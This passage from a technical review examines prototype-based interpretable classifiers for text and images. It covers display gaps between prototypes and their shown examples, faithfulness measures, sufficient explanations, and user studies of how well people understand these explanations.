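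$$m(x)=\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{R+\sigma-|\mu-x|}{R},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

where $R$ controls how gradually the span fades out. With $R=2$ and $\sigma=1$, positions up to one step from $\mu$ get the full weight, positions two steps away get half, and positions three or more steps away get none. ProtoLens applies these weights to the text, encodes the result, and compares it with the prototype.

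If the weights remove the other words before this second encoding, those words can affect the final similarity only by influencing which span the model chooses. That would be an improvement over Proto-lm. The paper's equation places the weights before the encoder, but the accompanying sentence refers to refining "token embeddings". If those embeddings had already passed through the encoder, they would still contain information from the removed words.

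In one of Wei and Zhu's examples, ProtoLens extracted "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" from a negative film review and gave it a similarity of 0.676 to a prototype whose examples describe people forcing themselves to sit through a film. By itself, the phrase could have come from an enthusiastic review. The model may have matched only the idea of watching to the end, or complaints elsewhere in the review may have contributed to the score. A reader who has just read the whole review will probably assume that the phrase expresses reluctance. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and illustrate the spans with examples like this one, but they don't test whether the spans account for the scores.

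*ProtoSiTex* also divides the text first, cutting sentences at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons, and then encodes the pieces. For each prototype, an attention step forms a weighted combination of *all* the pieces in the document, and a small network predicts labels from that combination. A separate step assigns each piece to its nearest prototype, and the piece receives that prototype's predicted labels.

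The explanation shows only the assignments. In a hotel review, a reader might see a remark about the view linked to a prototype labelled "location", while the label partly reflects a complaint about breakfast. This form of spatial misalignment follows from the model's equations, although the paper doesn't measure its size. The paper calls the model "semi-interpretable", partly because of this attention step.

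Punctuation is also a crude guide to where one idea ends. A review in the paper praises a "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls". This phrase has no commas, so it forms a single piece, and the model assigns each piece to only one prototype. People labelled the review as about both the room and the location, but the model predicted only the room.

For the same paper, annotators labelled 3,002 hotel reviews and highlighted the phrase behind each label. Researchers could compare these phrases with the ones a model highlights. But a match wouldn't establish that the model's highlights are faithful, because it could highlight a sensible phrase and still have based its prediction on other words.

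### Removing words one at a time

Fanconi and colleagues identify important words by deleting each token in turn, encoding the shortened sentence again, and finding the deletion that most reduces the similarity to the prototypes behind the prediction. They remove that token permanently and repeat the process up to ten times. Because the encoder processes each shortened sentence from scratch, the method detects the importance of a "not" that changes the encoding of "good". It is slow, however, since ten rounds on a 20-token sentence take 155 encodings.

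The number of highlighted words depends on how quickly the similarity falls as tokens are deleted. Fanconi and colleagues highlight the fewest deleted tokens that account for at least 75% of the total drop after ten deletions. Suppose the similarity starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.70, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.56 after the first four deletions, and to 0.50 after ten. The total drop is 0.30, and 75% of that is 0.225. Three deletions account for 0.22 and four for 0.24, so the interface highlights four tokens. But no highlighted word accounts for the similarity of 0.50 that remains after ten deletions. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume removing ten tokens can erase the similarity between any two sentences.

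Deleting one token at a time can also miss words that duplicate each other. If a review says "dull and boring", deleting either word may change little because the other remains, so the method may pick a less important word first.

The same procedure can highlight words in the prototype's sentence by deleting them one by one and measuring the similarity to the input, so the highlighted words can differ between inputs. Highlighting addresses the ambiguity of whole sentences more directly than anything in Proto-lm. In the restaurant example, highlighting "never said sorry" would favour the reading about apologies.

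### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To evaluate the highlighted words, Fanconi and colleagues used two common measures of faithfulness. If $x$ is the input, $r$ the highlighted words and $c$ the predicted class, the measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=P(c\mid x)-P(c\mid x\setminus r)\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=P(c\mid x)-P(c\mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a low value is good. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being negative. If that probability falls to 37% without the highlighted words and to 87% with only those words, comprehensiveness is 53 percentage points and sufficiency is 3.

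On film reviews, the prototype classifier scored 52.90 points for comprehensiveness and 2.63 for sufficiency. An older model that selects words as part of its prediction scored 19.12 and 5.81. These scores are the best direct evidence that the words a text prototype classifier highlights matter to its predictions.

But the comparison favours the prototype classifier, because its method chooses words whose deletion reduces the similarity behind the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures the effect of deleting them. The two models also differ in accuracy (82.65% against 73.84%) and in other ways. Both measures also depend on how many words a method highlights. Highlighting every word would give a perfect sufficiency of 0 and, in most cases, a high comprehensiveness. Fanconi and colleagues' method can highlight up to ten tokens, and the four sample reviews in their paper have only 16 to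 22 words. Comparing the results with those for the same number of randomly chosen words would help show how much the choice of words contributes.

More importantly for prototypes, both measures are based on the probability of the class. Deleting a word can replace one negative prototype with another as the best match and leave that probability almost unchanged. Sufficiency would then look excellent even though the explanation had changed completely. Sufficiency also averages positive and negative differences, so a small average can hide large changes in individual reviews.

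The measures also don't test the displayed sentence. Fanconi and colleagues deleted words only from the input and didn't evaluate the words they highlight in prototypes. In a model without projection, replacing every displayed sentence with an unrelated one wouldn't change the scores of a method that highlights only the input. A more relevant test would delete the highlighted words from either the input or the displayed sentence and measure how much the input's similarity to that prototype falls.

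Xie and colleagues also report comprehensiveness and sufficiency for Proto-lm, but they remove prototypes instead of words. They set the weights of the most similar prototypes to zero and measure the change in the logit of the predicted class. Removing more of these prototypes generally lowered the logit further. This confirms that the decision relies on the prototypes with high scores, which is expected because the logit is a weighted sum of those scores. The test provides no evidence about the shaded words or the training texts that represent the prototypes.

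### Measuring the display gap

In models that never project their prototypes, each of those training texts lies at some distance from the vector that the model uses. If $p_j$ is the prototype and $e_j$ is the encoding of its displayed example, this display gap is

$$g_j=\lVert p_j-e_j\rVert$$

Word-level highlighting doesn't solve this problem. Since no text corresponds exactly to $p_j$, deleting words from the displayed example can show why that example resembles the input, but the model never compared the two.

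Xie and colleagues measured the average gap between prototypes and their displayed texts on two datasets, after normalising the distances. The prototypes in Proto-lm were about as close to their texts as those in ProtoTEx, and much closer than prototypes trained with ProtoPNet's loss. This confirms that the gap also exists for text. But an average can hide a few prototypes with very large gaps, and distance alone doesn't show whether an explanation is misleading.

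In the invented sentiment classifier, the positive prototype is at $(0,1)$, its displayed example "Great food, kind staff" is at $(0.3,\,0.6)$, and the review is at $(0.2,\,0.9)$. The explanation is about the distance between the review and the prototype, which is 0.22. The gap between the prototype and the sentence that supposedly explains the review is 0.5, more than twice as large.

Another useful measure is how often the displayed examples would rank differently from the prototypes. Suppose the classifier again has its second positive prototype at $(0.6,\,1.2)$, with a displayed example at $(0.5,\,0.9)$. These are the squared distances from the review:

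| | To the prototype | To its displayed example |
|---|---|---|
| First positive prototype | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second positive prototype | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The model clearly ranks the first prototype highest, so the interface shows "Great food, kind staff". But the other displayed sentence is slightly closer to the review. An auditor could calculate how often this happens across a test set.

The most direct test is to replace every prototype with the encoding of its displayed example, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and count how many predictions change. This amounts to projection without further training. The drop in accuracy that Friedrich and colleagues found after projection suggests that the effect can be substantial.

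The gap between a prototype and what the user sees is unusual in ProtoLens, because ProtoLens ties each prototype to several sentences at once. During training, it finds the three most similar sentences among a set of representative candidates, averages their encodings, and moves the prototype towards that average. If the prototype is already close, it lands approximately on the average. The user sees all three sentences and can guess the shared feature more easily than from a single example. But the average of three encodings usually isn't the encoding of any sentence, and the prototype can drift away again as training continues. Removing this alignment step lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on five datasets, so it helps classification, but that doesn't establish that the prototypes represent the feature the three sentences appear to share.

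### Prototypes that can be viewed directly

*ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) makes the prototype itself visible, so it doesn't need to display an example. The model turns a document into a coloured image in which each word is a pixel and each sentence is a row. Hue represents topic, saturation sentiment, and brightness emphasis. Extra rows between the sentences show how these properties change. Each class has two prototypes, which are images in the same format. The model aligns a document's rows with a prototype's and shows where they differ, and whether they differ in topic, sentiment or emphasis.

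This removes the display gap, since the user sees the prototype's actual values. But spatial misalignment can return, because the maps of differences compare the original pixels, while the model calculates its similarity score from both images after a convolutional encoder has processed them. The encoder's first layer keeps the colour channels separate, but later layers can mix them, so a visible difference in sentiment may contribute little to the score.

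The design is also much less accurate. On product reviews with ten classes, it reached 41.5%, compared with 61.8% and 64.7% for two ordinary text classifiers. An ordinary classification layer using the same coloured images reached 62.1%, so the colours didn't cause the loss. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki attribute it to the matching with prototypes, which is the part that was supposed to make the decision understandable. They trained on only 10,000 documents for six passes, so longer training might narrow the difference. They also didn't test whether people can read a document's topic and sentiment from its colours.

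## From prototype scores to the decision

Once a prototype classifier has computed its scores, a reader can usually check the rest of the calculation by hand. Das and colleagues base their claim that ProtoTEx's explanations are faithful by design on this last step. A bias term would favour one class whatever the input was, so they leave it out. (In early experiments with normalised distances, including it made no difference.)

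The claim holds for that step, since 20 scores and 40 weights fully determine ProtoTEx's prediction. But BART-large without prototypes also ends in a linear layer, which multiplies the numbers in its sentence vector by weights and adds the results. People don't usually call that an explanation, because a reader can't tell what the numbers stand for. Prototypes are supposed to give each number a meaning, but that meaning depends on the encoder. Even when the linear layer uses a score correctly, the reader may have to guess what made it high, as with the Franken sentence. The objection applies to both text and image networks, since the encoder does most of the computation in both.

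Even in the last step, it can be unclear which prototypes a decision relied on. Suppose again that ProtoTEx's normalisation takes the average over the prototypes, and that a sentence has normalised distances of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 to three of them. With weights of −1, −0.5 and 0 for propaganda, the logit is 1.22, and all of it comes from the nearest prototype. Adding 1 to every weight gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The logit is still 1.22, but now all of it comes from the furthest prototype. Because normalised distances add up to zero, both sets of weights give the same logit for every sentence, so we can't tell from the predictions which prototype mattered. Das and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking prototypes by their closeness to the input, but that ranking ignores the weights, so a prototype that hardly affects the decision could come first.

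### The penguin with a royal beak

The sum is also a complete explanation only if the user sees every score in it. ProtoPNet's bird classifier adds up 2,000 weighted scores, but its interface typically shows about ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) worked out how many scores a user needs to see before the hidden ones can no longer change the predicted class. They count an explanation as sufficient if every input that fits it gets the same predicted class. They call this an abductive latent explanation, "latent" because it states conditions on the encoder's vectors instead of on pixels.

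In the version closest to ProtoPNet's display, the explanation lists the highest scores. This also tells the user that no hidden score is higher than the lowest one on the list. Soria and colleagues illustrate it with an invented network that distinguishes two species of penguin:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
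| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins by 115 to 47, and an interface that shows only one prototype would show the royal's beak as the reason. Another photograph could score 6 and 7 on the two emperor prototypes and the same as before on the rest. The emperor would then win by 137 to 115, but the royal's beak would still have the highest score, 8, so the interface would show the same explanation for both photographs.

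The method checks whether a list is sufficient by giving the hidden scores the values that most favour the rival class. Suppose the user also sees the second-highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch. No hidden score can then be higher than 3, so the worst case is 3 for the emperor's beak and for the black back, and 0 for the royal's crest. The royal still wins, by 95 to 81, so two scores are enough. The second score helps by limiting the hidden ones, even though it is evidence for the wrong species.

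Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. These are the average numbers of scores that a sufficient explanation needed on five of them:

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | – |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
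| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading for the models they used, but the averages don't quite show that. Correct predictions about cars needed 12.3 scores on average, so ten may often have been enough, and the paper doesn't report how often they were. The standard is also strict, because the worst case can include combinations of scores that no photograph would produce. Still, the average for birds is so far above ten that the usual display guarantees very little for birds. Wrong predictions needed more scores on average, so an unusually long explanation could be used as a sign that the model may be mistaken.

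### Twenty prototypes or two thousand

Nobody appears to have calculated sufficient explanations for a text prototype classifier, and Soria and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work. But text models that show only their top prototypes have the same cause of the problem. In their user study, Das and colleagues showed five of ProtoTEx's 20 prototypes. The critique therefore carries over, although it is unconfirmed for text.

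If a model has 20 prototypes, its explanations can show all of them so that no score is hidden. A person can read 20 sentences in a few minutes. Showing every prototype isn't practical for Proto-lm, whose accuracy kept rising until it had about 1,000 prototypes.

If the interface shows only some of the 20 prototypes, image results give a rough idea of how many it might need. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other image networks. On birds, ProtoPNet needed 314 scores on average, about 16% of its prototypes. ProtoPool, which has far fewer prototypes because its classes share them, needed 67, or 30.5%. A text model that needed 30% of its 20 prototypes would have to show six, one more than Das and colleagues did. The true share could be higher, since each prototype probably matters more when there are so few.

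The design of the linear layer also affects how many scores an explanation needs. PIP-Net needed only 18 on birds. Its weights are never negative and most are zero, so the few prototypes with a nonzero weight for the predicted class determine that class's logit exactly, and the explanation only has to limit the scores of the other classes. ProSeNet, the text model that compares whole short reviews, also rules out negative weights, which should help in the same way if many of its weights are zero.

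A model that adds up plain distances is harder to explain with a short list. ProtoPNet's similarity scores can't fall below zero, so every score left off the list has a known range. With plain distances, a list of the nearest prototypes shows only that the others are further away, with no upper limit. The invented sentiment classifier has its negative prototype at $(1,0)$ and its positive ones at $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,\,1.2)$. The review at $(0.2,\,0.9)$ has a squared distance of 0.05 to the nearest prototype, which is positive. A user who knows only this can't rule out that the other positive prototype is so far away that the negative class wins.

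The positions of the prototypes rule this out. The two positive prototypes are 0.63 apart, and the review is 0.22 from the nearer one. By the triangle inequality, the review is at most 0.86 from the other, a squared distance of about 0.73. The negative prototype is 1.41 from that nearer positive prototype, so it is at least 1.19 from the review, a squared distance of about 1.42. With the same weights as before, the positive logit is at least −0.78 and the negative logit at most −1.42, so one score and the prototype positions are enough to guarantee the prediction.

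Soria and colleagues used the same inequality to shorten explanations. On CIFAR-10, it cut the average explanation for a correct prediction from 36.9 scores to 6.6. Their encoder produced a single vector for each of these images, much as ProtoTEx's encoder does for each sentence, so whole-sentence models might benefit too. But on the datasets with 7 by 7 grids, the method needed hundreds of patch-prototype pairs even for correct predictions. The guarantee also relies on the distances between prototypes, which the user doesn't see, so it would help an auditor with access to the model more than someone reading a few displayed sentences.

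### Explaining that something is absent

Some text tasks include a class with no features of its own, such as the ordinary sentences in ProtoTEx's data or the irrelevant documents in a search. Bird species datasets have no such class, though a medical image dataset with a "healthy" class would.

ProtoTEx has a single prototype for ordinary sentences, called the negative prototype. Without it, the model could recognise these sentences only by their distances from the propaganda prototypes. Das and colleagues tested a simpler version without the negative prototype, and its macro-F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the full model. Most of the difference was in detecting propaganda, where F1 was 0.40 for the simpler version and 0.64 for the full one. For ordinary sentences, the scores were 0.83 and 0.85. But Das and colleagues also trained the simpler version's encoder and prototypes together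 instead of in alternating loops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative prototype.

Das and colleagues report that the nearest prototype was always the negative one for ordinary sentences and always one of the others for propaganda. If this were true when each sentence was compared with all 20 prototypes, choosing the class of the nearest prototype would give perfect accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a macro-F1 of 0.75. Perhaps they compared each sentence only with the prototypes of its own class, as some of the training steps do.

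The negative prototype may improve predictions, but it doesn't explain them well. It has only one nearest training sentence, so the interface illustrates it with the same example for every ordinary sentence. If the interface shows five prototypes, at least four must be propaganda prototypes, even when the model classifies the sentence as ordinary. A user could easily take those examples as evidence of propaganda.

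A good explanation of why a sentence was classified as non-propaganda would have to show that the sentence is far from all 19 propaganda prototypes, because being close to any one of them might change the classification. Showing only the top few prototypes is therefore especially unsuitable for this class.

### Prototypes weighted by attention

In Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, the output layer receives a mixture of prototype vectors instead of a list of distances. The encoder turns the text into a vector $s$. Several attention heads, four in the main version, then compare it with each prototype $p_j$. Head $i$ first transforms both with learned matrices:

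$$q_i=W_i^q s\qquad\qquad k_{ij}=W_i^k p_j\qquad\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_{ij}}{d_k}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the transformed vectors, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the result into an attention score between 0 and 1. The head keeps the prototypes whose scores exceed a threshold, rescales those scores to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the transformed prototypes. The output layer classifies the text from all the heads' averages.

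Wen and colleagues consider this transparent because the attention scores show how much each prototype contributed to the mixture. But a prototype's effect on the decision also depends on what the output layer does with the transformed vector, so a prototype with a small share could push strongly towards one class. The rescaling also hides how good the matches were, since two prototypes that both score 0.9 get the same weights as two that both score 0.6. The model chooses the displayed example by comparing the original vectors, while attention compares the transformed ones, so the displayed text may not be the nearest to the prototype after the transformation.

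In the paper's main example, a customer praises a cheap, crowded diner, and the model correctly classifies the review as positive. Eleven of the 20 prototypes are active, including "Horrible experience! We waited for an hour for our food". Three of the four prototypes that the fourth head selects are complaints about waiting. They fit the review's warning about a wait, but the attention scores don't show why they didn't make the prediction negative. Another head selects prototypes about service, which the review never mentions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model inferred good service from the review. A simpler possible explanation is that some of those prototypes also praise the food.

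GAProtoNet was more accurate than earlier text prototype classifiers, but much of its lead may come from its encoder. On IMDB film reviews, its accuracy was 96.53% with RoBERTa-large and 92.79% with the smaller DistilBERT, which is close to ProtoTEx's 92.39%. Wen and colleagues leave user tests of the explanations to future work.

### Explaining one model with another

Prototype networks were meant to avoid the guesswork of post hoc explanations, but *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses prototypes in a post hoc method, ProtoSurE. The method trains a prototype classifier, called a surrogate, to imitate a large language model by learning from its predictions instead of the correct labels. The surrogate splits a text into sentences, compares each one with the prototypes, and adds up the sentences' contributions to each class. Its prototypes start at the centres of clusters of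 training sentences, and the user sees the training sentence nearest to each prototype.

The linear layer makes the explanation faithful to the surrogate's scores, but the user wants to know about the language model. Across four datasets and four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the surrogate and the language model gave the same label 89.58% of the time on average. For Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries from four categories, they agreed only about 70% of the time. When they disagree, the surrogate's explanation supports an answer that the language model didn't give, so an interface should at least warn the user.

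The language model and the surrogate can agree on a label for different reasons. Hotels with dirty rooms often have rude staff too, so the two models would usually agree even if the language model relied on comments about the staff and the surrogate relied on comments about the rooms. To reduce this risk, when ProtoSurE encodes a sentence, it uses scores for how much each word influenced the language model. This raised agreement by less than one percentage point, and the scores come from another post hoc method with its own errors.

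ProtoSurE also ranked best on average against four post hoc methods across six measures of faithfulness. But such measures concern which sentences mattered to the language model, and a sentence can matter for reasons unrelated to the prototype it matches. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's approximation. Text prototype classifiers that make their own decisions don't have this problem.

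### Removing prototypes from a language model

The language model in *Prototype Language Models*, called PRISM, has prototypes of its own. Before predicting each word, the network summarises the text so far in a vector $z$. PRISM compares $z$ with thousands of prototypes, keeps a small number of the best matches, and adds them up, each multiplied by its cosine similarity $a_i$. Whatever this sum fails to capture is the residual, $r$. An output matrix $W$ then turns the vectors into a logit for every word in the vocabulary:

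$$Wz=Wr+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

Each prototype therefore raises or lowers the scores of the same words whenever it is active, in proportion to its similarity to the input. After "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype raises "bit", another raises "help", and a third raises "love" and "patience". The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored about the same on seven benchmarks as an ordinary language model after the same amount of training on one dataset, but 2.35 percentage points lower after training on another dataset.

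The equation always balances because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes miss. If someone replaced all the prototypes of a finished model with random vectors, the residual would grow to make up the difference and the model would predict exactly the same words. ProtoViT, by contrast, lost at least a little accuracy when its bird prototypes were exchanged for car prototypes. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the prototypes matter.

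The researchers obtained such evidence by removing one part of the sum at a time from a small model trained on simple children's stories. The full model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 3.5. It rose to 6.6 without the residual and to about 11,000 without the prototypes. The prediction depended mostly on the prototypes, although the residual also mattered.

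Looking at the nearest training examples couldn't have shown this, since a vector can lie close to real text and have no effect on the output. A vector far from real text can also affect the output. When the researchers left out the training losses that pull prototypes towards real text, the prototypes' average similarity to the nearest context fell from 0.987 to 0.179, yet removing them did almost as much damage as removing prototypes trained with the losses. In one story about a birthday cake, the top prototype favoured words such as "cake" and "pastry" with the losses, but "tiger" and "gorilla" without them. An explanation therefore needs both removal, which shows whether the model depends on a prototype, and the nearest examples, which help show what the prototype represents.

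The researchers also amplified or suppressed selected prototypes while the 1.6-billion-parameter model was writing. Amplifying a group of prototypes about science and technology turned a passage on phishing towards browser security tools. In a larger test, they used keywords to find 86 prototypes (out of 16,384) that favoured sexual words, then suppressed them. Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the quality rating hardly changed.

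Part of this result follows from the equation, because subtracting vectors that favour sexual words must make those words less likely. Subtracting a prototype's contribution once would cancel it, but the researchers subtracted it five times, which pushes the model away from those words. The test shows that the prototypes can control the text, but not how much the unaltered model relied on them. It also shows that quality survived, which the equation doesn't guarantee. Each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so the effect on a whole passage is hard to calculate in advance.

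In another experiment, a small add-on trained to strengthen or weaken the active prototypes raised average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by 2.72 percentage points. An equivalent add-on gained only 0.32 points when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a finished model's vectors into simpler parts. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the add-on changed the answer from "white light" to "heat" by weakening a prototype about colours and strengthening others about electricity and heat. The prototypes evidently contain information that the model hadn't fully used, and a reader can see which ones changed the answer.

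All these tests concern the last step, as in ProtoTEx. PRISM's prototypes come after the network has computed $z$, and the researchers propose adding prototypes to earlier layers. *Prototype Transformer* has prototypes in every layer, where they control how information passes from earlier words to later ones. These prototypes are learned parameters that aren't tied to training examples, so critiques of displayed examples don't apply to them. That model offers a way to inspect what the encoder computes, but it doesn't explain a decision by pointing to a similar text.

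## What readers gain from the explanations

A prototype explanation should be useful to its readers, for example by helping them notice a wrong prediction, work out what the model would do with another input, or find a fault that someone can fix. Only experiments with people can show whether it does, and there are more of these experiments on images than on text.

### Believing a wrong prediction

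In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first studies of this kind on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which colour the important parts of a photograph and don't use prototypes. They recruited 50 people for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants didn't see the names of the bird species, so they had to judge the explanations instead of relying on their knowledge of birds. For ProtoPNet, participants saw pairs of matching patches without the scores or weights.

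In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones with ProtoPNet, and 66.0% and 62.8% with ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for a conclusion one already has in mind. They conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong.

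That conclusion fits ProtoTree better than ProtoPNet, because participants varied so much that ProtoPNet's 53.6% can't be distinguished from the 50% expected from guessing. The study also had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given participants nothing to judge. It therefore shows that people often accept wrong predictions that come with explanations, but not that the explanations made them more willing to do so.

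The distinction task was harder. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. When the models had classified the photograph correctly, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM's coloured regions. Guessing would give 25%. When the models were wrong, participants' accuracy fell to 26.4% for GradCAM and 32.0% for BagNet, but Kim and colleagues didn't run that version with the prototype networks.

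The closest text study tested ProtoTEx, the propaganda detector. Das and colleagues collected 540 responses to 20 sentences from news articles, across two tasks. ProtoTEx had misclassified ten of the sentences, and participants knew that it would be wrong half the time. In the first task, they judged whether each sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without help, but only 44% of the time when shown five random training sentences as a supposed explanation.

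Other participants saw the model's prediction and the training sentences nearest to the five most influential prototypes. Their accuracy was 84% when the model was always right, 67% when it was right three quarters of the time, and 26% when it was always wrong. Das and colleagues created these conditions afterwards by selecting responses to sentences that the model had classified correctly or incorrectly, in the proportions they wanted. The 84% and the 26% therefore describe the same model on two different groups of ten sentences.

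This makes the comparison with 59% unreliable, because that figure covers all 20 sentences. Sentences that are easy for the model may also be easy for people, who might have scored well above 59% on them without help. The paper doesn't give the unaided accuracy for each group.

ProtoTEx had misclassified half of the sentences that participants saw, and on this mix the explanations left people less accurate than they were with no help. In practice, ProtoTEx is right more often than that. Its F1 scores for the two classes imply an accuracy of about 79%. If we weight the correctly classified and misclassified sentences to match that accuracy, people with explanations and predictions would be right about 72% of the time. That is better than 59%, but they would do better still by always copying the model's answer.

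The image finding seems to recur on text. When ProtoTEx was wrong, people who saw only its examples were right 38% of the time, and those who also saw its prediction were right 26% of the time. Harder sentences could explain some of the drop from 59%, but not the difference between 38% and 26%, because both groups judged the same sentences. Testing a group that saw the prediction without examples would show whether the examples make the prediction more persuasive.

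### Whether the matches look alike to people

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no statistically significant relationship in either task, but the p-values they report (0.49 and 0.12) are what only ten data points would give, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

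Omid Davoodi and colleagues criticise this study in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. The study covered only two prototype networks and one dataset, and it used rating scales, which people interpret differently. It assumed that each prototype showed something meaningful. It grouped the prototypes by class and hid their scores, so participants didn't see how the network had reached its decision. It also marked regions with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover much more than the part that matched.

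Davoodi and colleagues tested six part-prototype networks on birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They outlined the matching region more closely and asked people who had passed a qualification test to choose between options instead of giving ratings. In one experiment, participants saw prototypes from two networks and chose the one whose marked region showed a relevant part of the animal or car and little else. In a second, they saw two pairs of images, each showing a prototype and the region it matched, and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer. In these two experiments, they could also answer "both" or "neither". The last column of the table comes from a third experiment, in which people guessed the network's decision.

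| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and matched region similar | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Someone who inspects only a network's prototypes can get far too good an impression of its explanations. In ProtoTree, nearly 90% of the prototypes were acceptable by themselves, but people judged only 35% of the matches to be similar.

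The similarity figures may be somewhat too low. The instructions were to select the closer pair, so some people may have chosen only the better of two good pairs. People might also accept well under 100% of pairs that another person had matched by hand, and knowing that rate would help in judging the figures. Still, no network reached 50%, and most of those designed to improve on ProtoPNet did worse.

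Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the seven animal groups with only one prototype for each, even though those prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. A prototype only has to be closer to images of its own class than the other prototypes are, and it can be so without resembling them. Likewise, ProtoTEx's single prototype for ordinary sentences can be closer to those sentences than the other prototypes are without being similar to them.

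The nearest equivalent to the second experiment for text is Hong and colleagues' survey about ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a review to a prototype. Of the 111 people surveyed, 42 described themselves as non-technical. Participants saw a sentence and either chose the most appropriate of three prototypes, one matched by the model and two picked at random, or answered "none of the above". They agreed with ProtoryNet significantly more often than with ProSeNet, which matches whole reviews. Non-technical participants did about as well as those with advanced knowledge of neural networks.

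This is an easier test than the image one, because the model's choice only has to look better than two random prototypes. If the model's choice is a complaint and the other two are compliments, a reader can pick it out by tone alone. The survey also compares two prototype models with each other, so it doesn't show how good the matches are in absolute terms.

One of the paper's examples shows how a match can mislead. A happy customer wrote "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it", and ProtoryNet matched this to a sentence from someone who would rather spend that kind of money where the service is good. Both sentences are about price, but the model gives the second a strongly negative sentiment score (0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1). It still correctly classified the whole review as positive.

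### Guessing the model's decision

In the third experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, people guessed ProtoPNet's decisions correctly 96% of the time, compared with 54.5% in HIVE, but they had more information. They saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes, each with its class number and a confidence level relative to the top score. They were also told that the network's decision depends on how similar the prototypes are and how often each class appears. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 14, including the strongest, a participant can answer "14" without looking at the pictures.

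The experiment therefore tests whether people can follow the final sum, which is the easiest part of the network to understand. In HIVE, participants had to rely on the patches. The two results are compatible because people can add up evidence without being able to judge its quality.

Davoodi and colleagues also left out the hardest cases by using only images for which the top ten prototypes alone led to the same decision as the full set. This sensibly avoided asking people to guess from incomplete evidence, but the results don't cover decisions that depend on more prototypes. On bird photographs, ProtoPool made the same decision with ten prototypes only 12% of the time, and with 100 of its 202 prototypes only 39%. Even its poor result of 48.8% comes from the cases that were easiest to explain. Because ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, participants also saw three class numbers per prototype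 and couldn't simply count them.

In the second task of the ProtoTEx study, participants guessed the model's decision correctly only slightly more often with the model's own examples than with random ones (50% against 43.3%). Das and colleagues put random guessing at 40%, because two of the five possible answers counted as correct and one was "I have no idea". The published percentages fit 60 responses per condition, which would mean 30 correct answers against 26.

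Most of that small gain came from fewer people choosing "no idea" when they saw the model's own examples. Of the answers given, about 56% were correct with random examples and 54% with the model's. The prototypes seem to have made people more confident without making their answers more accurate. Participants did better when the model was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%), which suggests they were partly judging the sentence for themselves and assuming the model would agree.

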